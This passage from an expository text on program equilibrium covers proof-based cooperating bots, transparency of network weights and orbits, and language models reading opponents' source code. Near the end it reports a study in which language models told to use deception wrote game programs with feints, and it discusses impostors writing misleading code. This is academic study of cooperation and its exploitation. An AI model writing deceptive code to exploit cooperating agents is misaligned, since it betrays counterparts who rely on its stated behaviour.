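Critch and colleagues showed that a version of the theorem holds for proofs of limited length, so for large enough k the search succeeds and both programs cooperate. This is an equilibrium, because if a player switches to a program that defects against DupocBot, DupocBot defects in return.

DupocBot looks for a proof about its opponent's action and never checks whether the opponent's text matches its own. If the opponent is rewritten without changing its behaviour, true statements about its action stay true but their proofs can get longer, so a false refusal occurs only when the proof no longer fits within k symbols.

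This approach is easy when the opponent is an ordinary feed-forward network. Such a network always halts, so an agent can run it on the agent's own weights to see what it does. The calculation is a proof of the opponent's action, and the order and scale of the neurons don't affect the result. Proof search and Löb's theorem are needed when the opponent also tries to predict the agent.

DupocBot doesn't cooperate with every program that would cooperate with a copy of itself. CliqueBot, for example, defects against any program whose text differs from its own, so it and DupocBot defect against each other. DupocBot can also defect against opponents that cooperate with it. CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues settled the open question of what happens when DupocBot and CupodBot meet. Swapping the words "cooperate"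 and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and each proof into an equally long one, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot cannot be exploited, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Some outcomes remain unknown. One example is DupocBot's game against a program that searches for a proof that its opponent's text is exactly CupodBot's, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. This program cooperates with DupocBot, but only because its search fails. To prove this, DupocBot has to show that a search through all proofs of length k finds nothing, and nobody knows whether that proof fits within k symbols.

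### An agent that learns only the opponent's orbit

Duclaux and colleagues also study agents that see less than the opponent's full program. A transparency map τ turns each program into a belief, a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might have submitted. If agents see the exact program, that program has probability 1. If they see nothing, the belief is the same for every opponent.

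This model can describe an invariant reader precisely. Suppose the players submit weight vectors from a finite set, as they must when computers store numbers with limited precision. Let τ(w) be uniformly distributed over the permitted vectors in w's orbit. An agent that receives τ(w) learns which orbit the opponent's weights are in and nothing else about them.

Cooperation between copies remains an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues do not cover this case, but the proof is short. Let w be a weight vector whose network cooperates on the belief τ(w) and defects on every other belief. Like CliqueBot, the network needs some reference to itself, in this case to its orbit. Suppose the two players submit any two members of w's orbit, which may differ in neuron order and scale.

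- Both networks compute the same function as w, and both receive τ(w), so both cooperate and each player gets G.
- If a player switches to another member of the orbit, the function and the belief stay the same, so the payoff does too.
- If a player switches to a weight vector v outside the orbit, τ(v) differs from τ(w), because different orbits have no members in common. The opponent then defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

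No change pays, so the pair is an equilibrium. The argument works equally well if τ reveals only the realized function.

A theorem of Duclaux and colleagues shows how transparency can fail when players have less information. A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program and every belief that program might receive, some other program looks the same to the opponent and takes whichever action the player wants. If both players have undetectable deviations, transparency makes no difference, and the only pure equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, such a player can replace a cooperating program with an identical-looking one that defects, and the opponent cannot respond to the change. Revealing a program's orbit prevents this, because all members of an orbit behave alike.

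The table applies the model to network A in the situation x = −2, where A cooperates and A′ defects.

| What the reader learns | Networks that look the same as A | Which equivalents of A can cooperate in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | None | Exact duplicates |
| Orbit | B and all other reordered or rescaled copies | All members of the orbit |
| Realized function | All equivalent networks | All |
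| Output at x = −1 | A′ and many others | None |
| Nothing | All networks | None |

Duclaux and colleagues tested intermediate levels of transparency with eight hand-written programs, including DupocBot. They used the payoffs of the G = 3 game with one point subtracted from each. A program cooperated if it assigned enough probability to opponents with which it would cooperate. Some signals grouped programs by behaviour, and others by how similar their code was.

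Full cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. When programs required a probability of 0.8 and the signals grouped by behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required certainty, only full transparency produced full cooperation.

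At a required probability of 0.5, code similarity supported cooperation from 7% and behaviour only from 14%. This does not show that syntactic signals are better for recognizing copies, because all eight programs behave differently from one another. None of them form a pair like A and B, whose texts differ while their functions agree.

### Submitting readable code

Players could also avoid using weights. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that weight vectors are a poor way for agents to understand each other, because the vectors are long, opaque and not unique. They propose that agents instead submit source code, which a language model reads and responds to.

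In their method, the language model receives the opponent's code and writes a program. The program plays the game, and automatic tests check it for errors. The model uses the score and the test results to revise the program, and the players take turns repeating this process. Lin and colleagues report that the method worked in several coordination games and in a grid world where agents must work together to collect food. The players' interests largely agree in these games, so the results provide little evidence about whether the method resists impostors.

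Source code can also be rewritten without changing what it does, for example by adding spaces, as in Howard's program, or by renaming variables. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how much renaming affects language models' predictions of what a program will do. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They then removed the comments and replaced every name with a meaningless string.

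| Model | Original code | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoning step by step | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The stronger models lost little or nothing, so they mostly followed the code's logic and not its names. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones should make fewer mistakes. But the question covers only ten rounds against one opponent, so, like Crayton's lists of 15 actions, it misses any later defection. The renaming was also automatic, whereas an impostor's author can write deliberately misleading code. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told language models to use deception, those models wrote programs with feints, which no other group did.

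Code is easier to read than weights but harder to compare with certainty. No algorithm can decide equivalence for all programs in a general-purpose language, whereas an exact check for ReLU networks always finishes, though it may be slow. Players could have both readable policies and a reliable exact check by agreeing on a restricted language, such as state machines with a limited number of states. An agent could then read the opponent's policy and quickly test it for exact equivalence, but neither player could submit a strategy too complex for the language.
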